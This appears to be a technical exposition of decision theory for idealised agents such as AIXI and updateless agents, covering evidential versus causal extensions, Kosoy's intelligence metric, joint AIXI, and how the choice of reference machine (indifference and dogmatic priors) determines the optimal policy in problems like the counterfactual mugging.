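Nesov found another gap in the sketch. Two instances of the agent in one world may follow the same strategy but observe different things and receive different rewards. The sketch does not specify how to combine these rewards into a single score, and Nesov suspected that the idea of a reward signal might fail in such cases.

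### Treating the policy as evidence

In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter avoid conditionals with false premises by giving the agent probabilities for its own actions. Their environment model $\mu$ includes a hidden state $s$, such as the contents of Newcomb's opaque box, that can correlate with the agent's actions. The model must give every action a nonzero probability so that the agent can condition on taking it.

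For a single choice, the evidential value of an action uses $\mu(s \mid a)$, the probability of the hidden state given the action, while the causal value uses $\mu(s)$. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem errs with probability $\varepsilon$, and the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. For an evidential agent, one box is worth $1{,}000{,}000(1-\varepsilon)$ dollars and two boxes are worth $1{,}000{,}000\,\varepsilon + 1{,}000$ dollars, so it takes one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. For a causal agent, one box is worth 500,000 dollars and two boxes are worth 501,000, so it takes both boxes however accurate the predictor is.

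When the agent acts repeatedly, evidential theory splits into two versions. The action-evidential agent predicts the next percept from the history and its next action,

$$\mu(e_t \mid h, a_t),$$

and the policy-evidential agent also conditions on what it will do for the rest of its life,

$$\mu(e_t \mid h, a_t, \pi_{t+1:m}),$$

where $\pi_{t+1:m}$ is its policy from the next step to the end of its lifetime $m$. Causal theory does not split in this way, because actions that an agent sets by intervention carry no evidence about the hidden state. The authors implemented all three agents and ran them on five problems.

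| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| Newcomb with a contract | Does not sign, one box | Does not sign, one box | Signs, one box |
| Newcomb with looking | Does not look, one box | Does not look, one box | Indifferent to looking, both boxes |
| Toxoplasmosis | Does not pet | Does not pet | Pets |
| Sequential toxoplasmosis | Sees doctor, does not pet | No doctor, does not pet | Sees doctor, pets |

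The contract costs $300,000 and requires the agent to pay $2,000 if it takes both boxes. The causal agent signs because signing can influence the prediction, which comes later. In the toxoplasmosis problem, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats. Petting a kitten is pleasant and harmless, but it is evidence of having the parasite, so both evidential agents abstain. In the sequential version, the agent might meet a kitten and can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. The policy-evidential agent knows that it would not pet a kitten if it met one, takes this as evidence that it is healthy, and skips the doctor.

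An agent that conditions on a whole policy is still not updateless, because it also conditions on its history $h$. In Newcomb with looking, for example, both evidential agents refuse to look into the opaque box because they know they would take both boxes after seeing its contents. An updateless agent could look safely, since it would still take only one box.

In the counterfactual mugging, the policy-evidential agent refuses to pay once it has seen tails. It would still refuse if we tried to make it updateless by having it choose its entire policy at the start, without requiring each later action to be best at the time. In this framework, the agent conditions on a policy by conditioning on the set of complete histories in which its actual actions match that policy. Omega makes no request in histories that begin with heads, so these histories match both the paying policy and the refusing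 policy. Within them, choosing to pay is therefore no evidence that Omega predicted payment. For example, if the model gives even odds that the agent would pay when asked, conditioning on either policy raises the probability of heads from 1/2 to 2/3 but leaves the chance of a reward after heads unchanged, so refusing still has the higher value.

The causal agent has a different weakness, in that its behaviour depends on which uncertainties the modeller puts into the hidden state. If the modeller rewrites the same probabilities with a single hidden state, the causal agent makes the same choices as the action-evidential one. AIXI's behaviour in Newcomb's problem is similarly ambiguous, since an environment can represent the contents of the box either as fixed in advance or as a response to the action. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* acknowledges that neither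 theory captures the link between an agent and an opponent that runs the same source code, because the link is logical and does not appear in a causal graph. It also notes that updateless decision theory, which is meant to capture such links, still had no explicit formalisation in 2015.

### Kosoy's updateless intelligence metric

Vanessa Kosoy proposed a formula in 2014, but it was a way to score agents, not a procedure that an agent could run. Kosoy started from Legg-Hutter intelligence, which places the agent outside the world, where nothing can damage or alter it. Kosoy wanted instead to score a program that runs on physical hardware inside the world.

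Kosoy's earlier post *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* treats an agent's code as a decision made by whatever creates the agent, such as a programmer or natural selection. An evidential score for the code conditions on the world having produced it, and so favours code that tends to appear in fortunate worlds. A causal score is calculated as if a miracle had inserted the code regardless of what came before, and so favours agents that take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. To avoid both faults, Kosoy considered a predictor of utility with limited running time and measured how much its estimate rises when it is given the agent's code. Being given the code would make no difference with unlimited time, because the predictor could already compute it, or with hardly any time, because the predictor could not use it. Kosoy proposed to judge the code at the running time where the estimate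 rises most.

This first version was not fully updateless, since its prior was a Solomonoff prior already updated towards a built-in model of the agent's surroundings. Kosoy listed difficulties with the counterfactual mugging among its faults. Another was that an agent that found its built-in model to be slightly wrong at an early time would lose all grounds for trusting its own mind. The second version separates the agent's hardware from the physical world:

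$$I_U(q) = \mathbb{E}_T\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[\,\mathbb{E}_L[\,U(Y(D)) \mid Q(X(T)) = q\,]\,\big]\;\Big|\;N\Big].$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $q$ | The agent's code, whose score the formula gives |
| $N$ | The rules of an idealised machine, for instance a universal Turing machine with extra registers for sensory input |
| $X$ | The history of the idealised machine, written as an infinite sequence of numbers |
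| $T$ | A random program that computes $X$, drawn from the Solomonoff measure restricted to programs that obey $N$ |
| $Q$ | A function that reads the agent's code off $X$, for instance from the program loaded at the start |
| $Y$ | The history of the physical world, also an infinite sequence of numbers |
| $D$ | A random program that computes $Y$, drawn from the unrestricted Solomonoff measure |
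| $U$ | A computable utility function that gives each physical history a value between 0 and 1 |
| $\mathbb{E}_L$ | An expected value under logical uncertainty, explained below |

For a given program $T$ for the idealised machine and program $D$ for the physical world, the innermost term of the formula estimates the utility of the physical history, assuming that the idealised machine runs the code $q$. The two outer expectations average this estimate over all programs $D$ and all permitted programs $T$, with more weight on simpler ones.

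The two programs send each other no signals, but they can still be logically connected. If $T$ describes a process that writes the agent's code, and $D$ describes a physical world in which a similar process builds robots, then assuming that the idealised machine runs $q$ lets us prove things about what the robots do. The robots may be imperfect copies, and accidents can damage them, but the idealised machine always obeys its rules. If $T$ and $D$ are unrelated, the choice of $q$ should make little difference to the estimate, much as world programs that never call S do not affect Dai's comparison.

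To compute the logical expectation, Kosoy writes the utility in binary and estimates each digit $d_k$ separately:

$$\mathbb{E}_L[\,U(Y(D)) \mid Q(X(T)) = q\,] = \sum_k 2^{-k}\,\mathbb{E}_L(d_k).$$

For each digit, one considers random strings of bits that encode a proof of one of two statements. One statement is that if the machine's code is $q$, the digit is 1, and the other is that if the machine's code is $q$, the digit is 0. The value of $\mathbb{E}_L(d_k)$ is the share of the total probability that belongs to proofs of the first statement. If the only such proofs were a 10-bit proof that the digit is 1 and a 12-bit proof that it is 0, the estimate would be

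$$\frac{2^{-10}}{2^{-10} + 2^{-12}} = \frac{4}{5}.$$

This partly answers Slepnev's objection about options that the agent does not take. If the machine's code is not $q$, both statements are true and both have proofs. But a proof that relies on this must first show that the code is not $q$, which may take many steps. A proof that follows the actual connection between the code and the physical world can be much shorter, and then it dominates. However, if it is easy to prove that the code is not $q$, both statements have short proofs of similar length, and the estimate for each digit moves towards 1/2 whatever the code would have done. Kosoy also acknowledged that this treatment of logical uncertainty was too simple to handle agents that reason about proof systems as strong as their own.

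The metric ranks the code that pays in the counterfactual mugging above the code that refuses, if the logical estimates work as intended. The physical programs include one for a world where the coin lands heads and one for a world where it lands tails. A short proof from the text of the paying code shows that it pays when asked, and therefore that Omega predicts payment and hands over the money in the heads world. The agent's observations don't reduce the weight of either world, so the comparison gives the same result as before the toss. The metric is therefore strictly updateless about the physical world. It conditions only on $N$, the rules of the hardware, which whoever applies the metric specifies in advance.

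Because $U$ depends on the whole physical history, the metric does not need a rule for combining the rewards of different copies, which Nesov had found missing from UDT-AIXI. But it does require a utility function for every possible world, including worlds with unfamiliar physics. Kosoy's example is an agent that cares about patterns in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. One chooses a way to translate any sequence of numbers into a history of such a grid, applies the agent's utility to the regions that obey the rules, and gives the other regions a default value such as zero. The translation is arbitrary, but Kosoy argues that its influence is limited, because a world that looks like the Game of Life under another simple translation has a counterpart under the chosen one, and the counterpart's program is longer only by the length of a converter.

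### Predicting actions and percepts together

Two works from 2025 put the agent inside the world more directly. They apply a simplicity prior to the entire sequence of actions and percepts, so a hypothesis has to account for the agent's behaviour as well as its observations.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study an agent they call joint AIXI. It uses Solomonoff's prior for the combined sequence and predicts the next percept by conditioning on the history and on its next action. A hypothesis $\nu_i$ has a posterior weight proportional to

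$$w_i\,\nu_i(h\,a_t),$$

where $\nu_i(h\,a_t)$ now includes the probability that the agent itself takes the actions in question. In ordinary AIXI, an action never changes the weight of an environment. In joint AIXI, choosing an action shifts weight towards hypotheses that predicted it, which makes joint AIXI an action-evidential agent with a universal prior.

Joint AIXI can fail to learn a very simple environment. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment whose only output is a one-bit reward equal to the agent's last action. AIXI's mixture contains this environment, so the probability it gives to the correct rewards never falls below some positive constant, whatever the agent does. But they prove that for some infinite sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI gives to the correct rewards falls to zero as the number of actions grows. These sequences are uncomputable, but AIXI-like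 agents are too, so uncomputability alone does not rule out such an agent taking those actions.

Rescaling the predictions at each step, as described in the previous section, partly fixes this failure. With this change, joint AIXI learns to predict every deterministic environment in its class, whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments with randomness, but they leave the question open. They also do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the harmful actions itself, because the proof of the failure lets an adversary pick them.

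In Meulemans and colleagues, hypotheses about the whole sequence are called universes. A universe combines a policy $\pi$ for the agent with an environment $\nu$, which may contain other agents. The prior can make the two parts dependent, so that learning about one gives information about the other. Meulemans and colleagues measure the dependence by

$$\log \frac{w(\nu,\pi)}{w(\nu)\,w(\pi)} \approx K(\pi) + K(\nu) - K(\nu,\pi) + \text{constant},$$

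where $w(\nu,\pi)$ is the prior weight of the universe and $w(\nu)$ and $w(\pi)$ are the total weights of universes with that environment and that policy. The approximation on the right is informal. It expresses how much shorter a joint description of the agent and its environment is than two separate ones. If the environment contains a copy of the agent, the joint description needs the agent's program only once, so two identical agents take roughly half as many bits to describe as two different agents of similar complexity. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a Solomonoff prior over universes always has this kind of dependence, on every reference machine, and that for some pairs of policy and environment it is arbitrarily strong.

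They show what this can do in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given earlier. Two identical agents care only about the current round, which rules out cooperating for the sake of future rewards. Each gives a prior probability of $\alpha$ to the other player having exactly its own policy, and $1-\alpha$ to the other player's policy being an independent draw from the same distribution. Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a policy drawn from this distribution defects in each of the first $k$ rounds if its opponent does too. If the players are copies, a run of $k$ mutual defections has probability $m_k$. If they are independent, it has probability $m_k^2$. After such a run, the odds that the other player is a copy are therefore

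$$\alpha : (1-\alpha)\,m_k.$$

As with AIXI, cooperating is better once the probability of a matching move, beyond what independent play would give, exceeds 1/2. The agents thus begin to cooperate at the first $k$ for which $\alpha > m_k/(1+m_k)$, and they cooperate forever after. Writing $m_\infty$ for the limit of $m_k$, which is the prior probability of a policy that keeps defecting forever against a defector, this eventually happens if and only if

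$$\alpha > \frac{m_\infty}{1 + m_\infty}.$$

For example, if $m_\infty = 0.1$, the threshold for $\alpha$ is about 0.09. Agents with $\alpha = 0.2$ defect at first and switch to cooperation when $m_k$ drops below 0.25, while agents with $\alpha = 0.05$ defect forever. Agents with $\alpha$ above 1/2 cooperate from the first round.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that a simplicity prior supports a large $\alpha$, because worlds with identical agents are simpler. This is plausible, but their theorem about dependence does not establish it for any particular game. The theorem guarantees strong dependence for some pairs of policy and environment, but cooperation here requires the total weight of identical agents to pass a specific threshold. That threshold also depends on the prior. Permanent defection is a very simple policy, so a simplicity prior raises $m_\infty$ too.

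Cooperation does not require a prior over universes either. In another of their examples, an agent that treats its environment as separate from itself gives weight $\alpha$ to an environment in which the other player copies its current move, and it cooperates under the same condition on $\alpha$. They regard a large weight on this environment as harder to justify, because the environment misrepresents how the game works. However, a universal mixture gives more weight to shorter programs, and copying a move takes very little code. Wyeth and Hutter use nearly the same environment as their example of the simplest possible environment. Nesov's prediction that two AIXI agents would defect therefore depends on the weights in the mixture.

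Joint AIXI and the agents of Meulemans and colleagues are not updateless, because they condition on their percepts and their own past actions at every step. They can still cooperate with a copy, because the copy moves at the same time and its move is still uncertain when the agent chooses. But in the counterfactual mugging, they have already seen how the coin landed, so they refuse to pay. Meulemans and colleagues mention functional and policy-evidential decision theory as important alternatives to the action-evidential theory they use, but set them aside as hard to formalise for an agent that acts repeatedly.

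## How the choice of reference machine determines the best policy

How an agent behaves towards predictors and copies often depends on how much weight its prior gives to a few kinds of world. AIXI, for example, takes one box in Newcomb's problem only if environments where the boxes' contents depend on its choice have more than a thousandth of the total weight. Under a universal prior, these weights depend on the reference machine, because the machine determines which programs are short. The choice of machine makes little difference to prediction in the long run, but it can make almost any policy the best one, as Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors*.

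### The invariance theorem

Let $U$ and $V$ be universal machines. Because $U$ can imitate $V$, some string of $c$ bits works as an interpreter: if we put it in front of any program for $V$, then $U$ produces what $V$ would have produced. The same interpreter works for every program, so for every object $x$,

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c.$$

An interpreter in the other direction gives the reverse inequality, so the two complexities never differ by more than a constant. This is the invariance theorem. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of LISP and Python, in which the shortest programs for a string differ in length by at most a fixed number of bits, however long the string is. The theorem requires machines that accept each other's programs unchanged after the interpreter. A machine that read its programs in unary notation, which writes a number as a row of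 ones, could still run any program, but its programs would be longer by much more than a constant.

In *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025) quote Kolmogorov's doubt that anyone could choose one language non-arbitrarily. Kolmogorov expected the complexities given by reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, a small difference compared with the complexity of *War and Peace*.

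For the Solomonoff prior, $c$ extra bits of program mean a factor of $2^{-c}$ in weight:

$$M_U(x) \ge 2^{-c}\, M_V(x).$$

*Realism about the external world* (2026) states the inequality in both directions. Such a factor has little effect on prediction over a long sequence. Suppose we score a predictor by logarithmic loss, which is $-\log_2 q$ when the predictor gave the actual outcome probability $q$. Its total loss on a sequence $x$ is $-\log_2 M(x)$, so a predictor that uses $U$ loses at most $c$ bits more than one that uses $V$, however long the sequence. If $c$ is 300 and the sequence has a million bits, the average excess is at most 0.0003 bits per prediction.

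Predictors that use different reference machines can disagree completely in the short run. Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, takes a natural machine and a string $s$ of a million coin tosses, and builds a second machine that prints $s$ when given the program 0. If a program begins with 1, the second machine runs the rest of it as the natural machine would. The probability of $s$ is about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ on the natural machine and more than 1/2 on the second, although the second needs only one extra bit to simulate the first. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) warns that invariance falls far short of showing that two universal priors make the same predictions. But a predictor that used Müller's second machine would recover quickly, because after the first bit that differed from $s$ it would predict as one using the natural machine would.

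The constant can matter more for predictors that only approximate the prior. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers a predictor that has learned to approximate one machine's prior and then receives data from another's. The guarantee on its average performance keeps the same form, but the approximation error can grow by a factor of order $4^c$, about a million when $c$ is 10.

### From predictions to policies

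Part of the theorem carries over. If the original machine runs on a new one with $c$ extra bits, every environment keeps at least $2^{-c}$ of its weight, so every policy keeps at least $2^{-c}$ of its value. But this guarantee is very weak. With $c = 7$, a policy worth 0.9 on the original machine could be worth as little as 0.007 on the new one, while a policy that was worth much less becomes the best. In prediction, the constant is added only once to the total loss, so its effect on the average loss shrinks as the number of steps grows, but here it multiplies the whole score. Evidence also may not correct a bad prior, since AIXI may never try the actions that it wrongly avoids.

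Designers of a reference machine can choose the weights almost freely. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved for sequences that the Solomonoff priors of all universal machines are exactly the same class as the universal mixtures. Choosing a machine therefore amounts to choosing weights, as long as every hypothesis has some weight and an algorithm can approximate the weights from below. Leike and Hutter use the related fact that a universal mixture over environments remains a universal mixture if we scale it down and give the freed weight to any single lower semicomputable environment. One environment can thus have a weight of 0.999.

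A single bit can change the best policy in the counterfactual mugging. No-mega pays 10,000 dollars to agents that would have refused Omega. If the prior covers worlds with predictors and the reference machine reserves the one-bit program 0 for No-mega's world, that world has a weight of at least 1/2, so refusing is worth at least 5,000 dollars. Paying is worth at most 2,475 dollars, even if all the remaining weight belongs to Omega's world. If the machine reserves the program 0 for Omega's world instead, and only these two worlds matter, paying is the better policy unless No-mega's world has almost a quarter of the total weight.

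### The indifference prior

Leike and Hutter's indifference prior makes every policy equally good for an agent with a finite lifetime of $m$ steps. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. The new machine $U'$ reads $m$ bits, $s_1$ to $s_m$, before the program proper, and uses them to scramble the agent's actions:

$$U'(s_1\ldots s_m\,p,\; a_1\ldots a_m) = U(p,\; a_1\oplus s_1,\ldots,a_m\oplus s_m).$$

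The symbol $\oplus$ means that the action switches to the other one if the bit is 1 and stays the same if the bit is 0.

Suppose the lifetime is one step. Let $p$ be a program on $U$ that gives a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 0. On $U'$, the program $0p$ gives the same rewards, and $1p$ swaps them. The two programs are equally long, so they have equal weight, and the two actions have equal expected reward.

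The same cancellation happens over a longer lifetime. Whatever actions the agent takes, the $2^m$ scrambling strings turn them into each possible sequence of actions exactly once. The new mixture is therefore

$$\xi'(e \,\|\, a) = \sum_{s}\;\sum_{p\,:\,U(p,s)\text{ begins with }e} 2^{-m-\ell(p)},$$

where $s$ ranges over all strings of $m$ bits. The actions $a$ do not appear on the right-hand side, so nothing the agent does changes the probability of any percept during its lifetime. Every policy has the same ex ante value, and what AIXI does depends only on how it breaks ties. For more than two actions, the machine can number them and add $s_k$ to the number of the $k$-th action, starting again from the beginning after the last one.

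This machine has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, and it must match the agent's lifetime, because if the agent lives longer, its later actions can make a difference again. An asymptotic guarantee is therefore of little use to an agent whose life is short compared with the constant. Leike and Hutter note that prediction has the same weakness. If the shortest program for a sequence has more than $m$ bits, the usual bound does not rule out a mistake at each of the first $m$ steps.

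### The dogmatic prior

The dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow any computable policy $\pi$ that somebody chooses in advance. Leike and Hutter define an environment $\nu$ that produces percepts exactly as the universal mixture $\xi$ does, as long as the agent acts as $\pi$ prescribes. The first time the agent does anything else, $\nu$ gives a reward of zero and continues to do so forever. The new prior is

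$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Because $\xi$ gives some weight to every environment, so does $\xi'$, which is therefore a universal mixture as well.

Let $\varepsilon = 0.01$, so that $\nu$ has a weight of 0.5 and $\xi$ a weight of 0.005. While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ assign the same probability to everything it sees, so the ratio between their weights stays at 100 to 1. The probability of $\nu$ is therefore $1/1.01$, or about 0.990, after any history in which the agent has followed $\pi$.

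Now suppose the agent considers departing from $\pi$. Write $V$ for the value of continuing with $\pi$ under the original mixture, and $W$ for the highest value that it could obtain under that mixture by departing. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the new prior,

$$\text{continuing is worth at least}\quad \frac{1}{1.01}\,V + \frac{0.01}{1.01}\,V = V,$$

$$\text{departing is worth}\quad \frac{1}{1.01}\cdot 0 + \frac{0.01}{1.01}\,W \le 0.0099.$$

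AIXI therefore keeps following $\pi$ whenever $V$ is above 0.01. Suppose $\pi$ is the policy of doing nothing. Under the original mixture, $\pi$ is worth 0.3 and the best alternative is worth 0.9. Under the dogmatic prior, $\pi$ is still worth 0.3, but the alternative is worth only 0.0089.

A small change to the reference machine is enough to introduce this prejudice. Leike and Hutter give $-\log_2 \varepsilon$ bits, rounded up, as the extra program length needed to run the original machine on the dogmatic one, which is 7 bits for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. For example, a machine could read a seven-bit header before each program. If the header is seven zeros, the machine runs the program as the original would. After any other header, it runs the program but also compares the agent's actions with $\pi$ and gives zero reward from the first mismatch onwards. Since 127 of the 128 headers lead to the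 punishing version, that version has a weight of about 0.992, and departing from $\pi$ is worth less than 0.008.

The dogmatic prior can make AIXI worse than chance at prediction. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for each correct bit, and $\pi$ gets only every third bit right. An agent that follows $\pi$ scores 1/3 on average, while one that tosses a coin scores 1/2. The bound on a Solomonoff predictor's mistakes doesn't apply here, because it assumes that guesses have no effect on what comes next, and this prior includes environments in which the agent loses all its later rewards if a guess departs from $\pi$. In the same way, AIXI can stay forever with one arm of a slot machine, even a poor one, provided that the arm's expected reward is not too close to zero.

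AIXI may still deviate from $\pi$ if the prospects of $\pi$ fall below $\varepsilon$, because it then has little to lose. An updateless agent with the same prior behaves identically, because $\nu$ responds only to actions. But if the prior also covers worlds that can inspect the agent's policy, an updateless agent can lose this option. For example, we can replace $\nu$ with a world that checks the policy's actions on all histories up to some length, gives zero reward from the start if any of them differ from those of $\pi$, and otherwise behaves like $\xi$. Every policy that fails the check now has an ex ante value below 0.01. If the ex ante value of $\pi$ is higher than that, the agent selects a policy that agrees with $\pi$ on all the checked histories, including those after which $\pi$ has no prospects left.

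### Consequences for measures of optimality

With a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI can come as close as we like to the performance of any computable policy $\pi$ in every environment, computable or not. Because of discounting, rewards after some step $k$ make almost no difference. There are only finitely many histories of up to $k$ steps, and $\pi$ has positive value after each of them under the original mixture, so we can choose an $\varepsilon$ below the smallest of these values. AIXI then follows $\pi$ for at least $k$ steps. If the smallest value is tiny, the header must be longer than seven bits. If the agent's lifetime is finite, the result also covers uncomputable policies, because a finite table can list all the actions that matter. In that case, every policy is the only optimal one under some universal mixture, apart from what it prescribes after histories it never reaches.

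Legg-Hutter intelligence depends on the reference machine. AIXI is guaranteed the highest score only when the test uses its own prior. On a given machine, some computable policies score as close to the minimum as we like. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior for one of these policies also scores near the minimum on the original machine. Conversely, for any computable policy, we can choose a machine on which it scores as close to the maximum as we like, so even a policy of doing nothing can count as almost maximally intelligent.

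Keeping the agent fixed and rigging the test is even easier. Suppose an AIXI's first action is $a_1$, and the test gives a weight of 0.99 to an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever after $a_1$ and 1 forever after any other first action. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and every policy that takes a different first action scores at least 0.99. Meulemans and colleagues concede that an unfortunate choice of weights can keep AIXI from ever learning to act optimally.

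Pareto optimality does not use weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is, as long as the class of environments contains all computable ones.

No rival dominates a policy $\pi$ if later rewards still count. A dominating rival would have to act differently from $\pi$ after some history that both can reach. Consider an environment that reproduces the percepts of this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes the action of $\pi$ and 0 forever otherwise. The policy $\pi$ does better than the rival in this environment, so the rival does not dominate it. The environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because its program needs to contain only one of the policy's actions. It also needs only finitely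 many states, so the criterion rules out no policy even for much smaller classes of environments.

Leike and Hutter go through the notions of optimality proposed for agents of this kind.

| Notion | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality in the true environment | The highest value in the environment the agent is actually in | The agent would need to know the environment in advance |
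| Pareto optimality | No other policy dominates it | Every policy qualifies |
| Balanced Pareto optimality | The highest Legg-Hutter intelligence | Depends on the reference machine |
| Self-optimisation | Convergence to the best value in every environment of a class that allows this | The class of all computable environments does not allow it |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | The gap to the best value shrinks to zero | No deterministic policy achieves it in all computable environments |
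| Weak asymptotic optimality | The average of this gap over time shrinks to zero | Achievable with added exploration, but AIXI does not achieve it |

Only weak asymptotic optimality is both demanding and independent of the reference machine. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proved a related property, strong asymptotic optimality up to a margin $\varepsilon$, for AIQI, an agent that predicts the returns of its actions directly instead of modelling its environment. The proof assumes a "grain of truth", meaning that the agent's prior gives the truth positive weight.

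Asymptotic optimality results are of little use to an updateless agent, which ranks policies by ex ante value. With ordinary discounting, nearly all of that value comes from the early steps, but asymptotic optimality doesn't constrain what a policy does in any finite number of steps. A policy could do nothing for the first million steps and still be asymptotically optimal. So could a policy that enters a trap, because every action is optimal once no action can improve the outcome.

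### The search for a natural machine

Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but it is hard to find a principle that excludes them without assuming what a good machine looks like. Hutter had suggested that the machine behind the prior should have a short interpreter on the reference machine, and one could also require a short interpreter in the other direction. Leike and Hutter give upper bounds on the lengths of both interpreters.

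| Machine | Bits needed to run it on the original | Bits needed to run the original on it |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | $K(U) + K(m)$ + constant | $m$ |
| Dogmatic | $K(U) + K(\pi) + K(\varepsilon)$ + constant | $-\log_2 \varepsilon$, rounded up |

A limit on both interpreter lengths can exclude the indifference machine for a long lifetime and the dogmatic machine for a complicated policy. It does not exclude the dogmatic machine for a simple policy such as doing nothing, because $K(\pi)$ is small. To rule out $\varepsilon = 0.01$, we would have to forbid seven-bit interpreters, but Kolmogorov expected even reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits. If we allow 100 bits, $\varepsilon$ can be about $10^{-30}$, and AIXI then follows $\pi$ unless the expected future reward from doing so is practically zero. Leike and Hutter's more fundamental objection is that the requirement only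 replaces one choice of machine with another, because we still have to decide which machine the interpreters must be short on.

Müller proposed weighting universal machines by how easily other universal machines can imitate them. The machine that prints a million random bits from the program 0 can imitate the natural machine with one extra bit, while the natural machine needs about a million bits to imitate it. Perhaps unnatural machines are in general hard to imitate. Müller turned this into a random walk over universal machines. At each step, the current machine reads one bit of input, and its behaviour on the rest of the input defines the next machine. A coin toss decides the bit, unless only one value leads to a universal machine, in which case the walk takes that value. If the walk had a stationary distribution, meaning a fixed long-run share of time on each machine, one could use those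 shares as weights to average the Solomonoff prior over all universal machines instead of choosing a single machine.

Müller proved that no stationary distribution exists. The proof uses an endless series of universal machines $M_1, M_2, M_3, \ldots$ in which $M_i$ reads $i$ bits. If they are all zeros, it turns into an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it turns into $M_{i+1}$. A walk that starts at $M_1$ stays in the series forever with probability

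$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{3}{4}\times\tfrac{7}{8}\times\cdots \approx 0.289.$$

The walk can therefore drift away through ever new machines and never return, so its time does not settle into fixed shares.

Some restricted sets of machines do have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, every machine in the set resets to one particular machine whenever a chosen word appears in its input. With a two-bit word, the walk spends at least a quarter of its time at that machine. But someone has to choose both the word and the machine. Müller also proved that no such set can be uniquely natural, because systematically renaming the outputs of all its machines produces another set with an equally good distribution. From this, Müller argues that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail, since strings describe objects only under some encoding and other encodings always exist.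 This broader conclusion is not a theorem, and it leaves open whether we have some outside reason to prefer one encoding.

Renaming rewards or actions in the reference machine can change which policy is best. Suppose a second machine runs the same programs as $U$ but reports each reward $r$ as $1-r$. Each machine can imitate the other with a short interpreter, and neither is obviously more natural. If we ignore the probability that semimeasures lose, AIXI on the second machine takes the same first action as an agent on $U$ that tries to minimise its reward. The indifference machine treats names for the actions neutrally by averaging over every way of renaming the two actions at each step, but this leaves the agent with no reason to prefer any policy.

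Other kinds of average over machines also leave the choice open. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, proves that if we give every universal machine some weight and mix their Solomonoff priors, the result is the Solomonoff prior of a universal machine. Conversely, suitable weights can produce any Solomonoff prior. To exclude bad priors by averaging, we would need a reason for particular weights, which is the original problem again. Young concludes that if some subclass of machines is better for induction, it must not allow arbitrary weights.

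Stricter definitions of universality do not help much. Kolmogorov required only that a language be optimal, meaning that its complexities exceed those of any other language by at most a constant. Solomonoff required that the machine imitate every other machine once it has read a suitable prefix. Bauwens and colleagues prove that both requirements allow exactly the same functions for plain complexity, the version in which one program may be the beginning of another. In any optimal language, they find a block of programs that are never the shortest for any object, and reassign those programs to run a universal machine. This makes the language universal without changing any object's complexity. For priors, Wood and colleagues show that Solomonoff's requirement is slightly stricter. The dogmatic prior still satisfies it.

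*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that everyone adopt one minimal machine as a Schelling point, a choice people converge on because they expect others to. People could still write programs in their preferred languages and count the interpreters as part of their background information. If the agreed machine has short descriptions of a few machines that the proofs rely on, its other details matter little to the guarantees for prediction. Agreement would let people compare policies by a common standard, but it would not show that the standard was good. Someone's interpreter could also introduce seven bits of dogma as easily as the agreed machine could.

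Algorithmic information theorists usually avoid the problem by proving only results that hold on every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* applies the same rule to a theory of what observers should expect, and counts as the theory's predictions only those that do not depend on the machine. Many results about prediction meet this rule, including the bound on total loss. But the rule gives an agent with a finite lifetime no basis for choosing among policies, because every policy is best on some machine, and all policies are equally good on the indifference machine.

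## What a poor prior costs an agent that never revises

A predictor with an unlucky reference machine loses a fixed number of bits and then recovers as evidence comes in, but an updateless agent chooses its policy only once, so the machine can affect the agent's choices for as long as the agent exists. In the counterfactual mugging, a seven-bit difference in length between two programs can determine whether the agent pays.

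### Seven bits in the counterfactual mugging

If a single program tosses the coin at random, heads and tails have equal weight on every reference machine. The following constructed example instead has two separate programs, one for a world where the coin lands heads and one for a world where it lands tails. Let $w_H$ and $w_T$ be their prior weights. The policy of paying is then worth

$$10{,}000\,w_H - 100\,w_T,$$

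and refusing is worth nothing. Paying is the better policy only if the tails world has less than 100 times the weight of the heads world, which allows a gap in program length of $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits. The table gives the value of paying for several gaps, with the two weights rescaled to add up to one.

| Extra length of the heads program | Weight of tails relative to heads | Value of paying | Policy |
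|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 1 | 4,950 dollars | Pay |
| 6 bits | 64 | 55 dollars | Pay |
| 7 bits | 128 | −22 dollars | Refuse |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | −90 dollars | Refuse |

An agent therefore pays if its machine makes the two programs equally long, but refuses if its machine makes the heads program seven bits longer than the tails program.

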